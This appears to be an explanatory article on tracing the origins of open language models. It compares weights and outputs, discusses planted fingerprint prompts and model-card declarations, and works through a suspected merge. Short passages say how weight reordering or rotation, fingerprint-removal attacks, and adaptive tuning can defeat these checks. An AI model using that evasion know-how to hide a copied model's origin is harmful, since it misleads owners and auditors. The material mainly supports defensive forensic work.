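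In a test on 13 public models with well-documented parents, the tool identified every parent correctly and matched none of 107 unrelated pairs. The sample is too small to show that errors are rare. Even if the pairs were independent, the tool could still wrongly match almost 3% of unrelated pairs and miss a fifth of real descendants.

The method can't align models of different depths, so it found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had extended a 32-layer model to 48 layers. Someone who deliberately reorders or rotates the weights can defeat three of its four comparisons. None of the four can detect distillation.

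Other tests cover some of these gaps. Under assumptions about how two models were designed and trained, *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) gives exact p-values for whether they began from independent random weights. A second version drops those assumptions and compares the models' internal activity. It can also match individual parts of models, and it showed how Meta had cut down Llama 3.1-8B to create the starting point for Llama 3.2-3B. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) uses singular values to distinguish models that share a base from those that only belong to the same series.

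A similarity score means little without scores from unrelated models to compare it with. Bin Adil and Aamir recount a dispute from July 2025, when an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. People argued over the number for days before anyone showed that unrelated pairs of models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. That range makes 0.927 suspicious, but no neutral party could repeat the analysis.

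### Comparing outputs

If the suspect runs only behind an API, an investigator can compare its answers with those of a possible parent. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give both models the same random, unfinished pieces of text and record the next token each one predicts. The similarity is

μ = matching tokens / number of prompts.

The test avoids prompts such as "To be or not to", which almost any model would complete in the same way. It measures how often the suspect model's outputs match those of control models that can't be its ancestors. It reports a parent only if the candidate parent's outputs match the suspect's significantly more often than every control's do, after correcting for multiple comparisons.

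Suppose the suspect matches the candidate on 45% of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 35%. The difference is about 4.6 standard errors, which is strong evidence. With 100 prompts, the same difference would be only about 1.4 standard errors, and the test would fail.

On more than 600 public models, the test found 80% to 90% of the real parents, and 90% to 95% of the parents it reported were correct. Most models in the test collections had a parent among the candidates, so a larger share of the matches would be wrong in a search where few suspects have one. None of the models had more than 4 billion parameters, so the rates may also differ for today's leading open models.

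The method assumes that a derived model still answers like its parent, which may not hold after heavy tuning. It also assumes that the controls show how similar unrelated models normally are. Two medical models trained separately on the same textbooks may agree often, and if the controls are general-purpose models, that agreement would look like descent. If a control descends from the candidate without the tester knowing, it raises the baseline and can hide a real match.

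Nikolić and colleagues didn't design their test to withstand a developer who knows how it works and alters the model's answers to avoid detection. *Stemma* (2026) allows for a developer who knows the general method but not the particular prompts.

Results for merged models show how comparing weights and comparing attention patterns complement each other. *AttnDiff* (2026) examined FuseLLM-7B, which was trained to combine the behaviour of three models instead of being made by averaging their weights. Its weights had a cosine similarity of 0.9997 with Llama-2-7B, but only 0.02 with OpenLLaMA and 0.00 with MPT. AttnDiff's test, which compares attention patterns, gave similarity scores of about 0.79 for both OpenLLaMA and MPT. These scores may reflect what FuseLLM-7B learned from the two models, but they need to be compared with scores for unrelated models.

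### Planted fingerprints

Before release, an owner can also train a model to give secret replies to secret prompts. Bin Adil and Aamir mention two such methods, instructional fingerprinting and Chain & Hash. To test a suspect model, the owner sends it the prompts and counts how many of the secret replies it gives, which works even through an API.

Fine-tuning data is unlikely to contain the secret prompt, so the reply may outlast a watermark spread across ordinary text. The owner also doesn't need every reply to survive. If an unrelated model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving each reply, its chance of giving at least three out of ten is about 1 in 8 million.

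The durability tests above didn't cover fingerprints of this kind, so their detection rates are weak evidence of how long a secret reply lasts. The closest evidence is that some of the preferences Li and colleagues planted through a grader's scores survived ordinary further training, but not training aimed at the mark. Bin Adil and Aamir also cite work by Nasery and colleagues, whose attacks defeated fingerprints that researchers had believed robust. Before release, an owner should tune and merge copies of the fingerprinted model and count how many secret replies survive.

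### What model cards declare

The simplest evidence of a modified model's origin is the developer's own statement. A model's page on Hugging Face has a field for its base model, but filling it in is optional and nobody verifies it. Horwitz and colleagues, cited by Bin Adil and Aamir, found that more than 60% of models there had no documented parent. Some of those models must be originals, so the share with an undeclared parent is somewhat lower.

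Merges are harder to record because a merged model has several parents. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) kept only the most downloaded parent of each merged model, to avoid counting the model several times. That is reasonable for statistics on model reuse, but a registry that did the same would lose the other parents. The study also had to filter out entries that listed a model as its own parent.

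Declarations about a model's origin can also be false. In June 2024, outsiders showed that a project called Llama3-V had largely copied MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Still, an accurate model card can record information that comparing weights will not reveal, such as the training data or the use of a teacher model.

| Evidence | What an investigator needs | Main advantage | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
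| Watermark in the weights | The key or a detector, and text from the suspect | Can work on text found online | Fine-tuning on varied text |
| Planted fingerprint | The secret prompts, and access to the suspect | Needs few queries | The owner didn't plant one, or someone removed it |
| Weight comparison | Both models' weights | Needs no preparation by the owner | Closed models, distillation, changed depth |
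| Output comparison | Access to the suspect, the candidate and good controls | Works on closed models | Heavy tuning, or similar training data |
| Declaration | The model card | Can name data and teachers | Missing or false |

### Working through a suspected merge

Suppose a company publishes a 7-billion-parameter model and says it trained the model from scratch. A rival suspects that the company merged two public models, A and B, both fine-tuned from Mistral-7B, and then tuned the result.

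The rival should save the model card, then compare the weights. All the models are public, the scan takes about two minutes, and neither A nor B needs to carry a mark. A strong match with Mistral-7B would already contradict the claim of training from scratch.

It wouldn't show that A and B were ingredients. All descendants of Mistral-7B have similar weights, so A, B and many unrelated fine-tunes could each have a cosine above 0.99 with the suspect. The next step is to subtract the base and compare only the changes:

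y − x₀ ≈ a(x_A − x₀) + b(x_B − x₀).

Here y is the suspect model's sampled weights, x₀ the base's, and x_A and x_B those of A and B. The fit estimates the shares a and b, and the base's share is the remainder. This works because separate tuning runs usually change the weights in nearly unrelated directions. Bin Adil and Aamir recovered shares of 37%, 35% and 29% for one merge whose published recipe was 36%, 34% and 30%.

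Any extra ingredient improves the fit a little, so the rival also needs to know how much better the mixture is than the best single parent:

gain = 1 − (error of the mixture / error of the best single parent).

An exact merge has a gain near 1, and a merge that was tuned afterward has a gain of about 0.4. A fine-tune that is related to A but isn't a merge can reach about 0.25 by chance, so the tool reports a merge only at 0.30 or above. A gain of 0.4 would support the rival's suspicion, but heavier tuning could push a real merge below the threshold. Even the merge whose recipe the tool closely recovered had a gain of only 0.22, and the tool classified it as ambiguous.

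The rival should include other fine-tunes of Mistral-7B in the fit, because omitting a parent model distorts the result. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out one model's true parent, the fit assigned 44% of the weight to a grandparent.

If the result is ambiguous, the rival can compare outputs. The controls should include other fine-tunes of Mistral-7B. If all the controls are unrelated models, A could pass the test simply because it shares a base model with the suspect.

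If the company offered its model only through an API, the rival would have to start with its outputs. If A's owner had planted a fingerprint, testing a few secret prompts would be quicker and could give clearer evidence about A, but none about B. A watermark in A's weights would be a weaker starting point, because both the merge and the later tuning would have diluted it.
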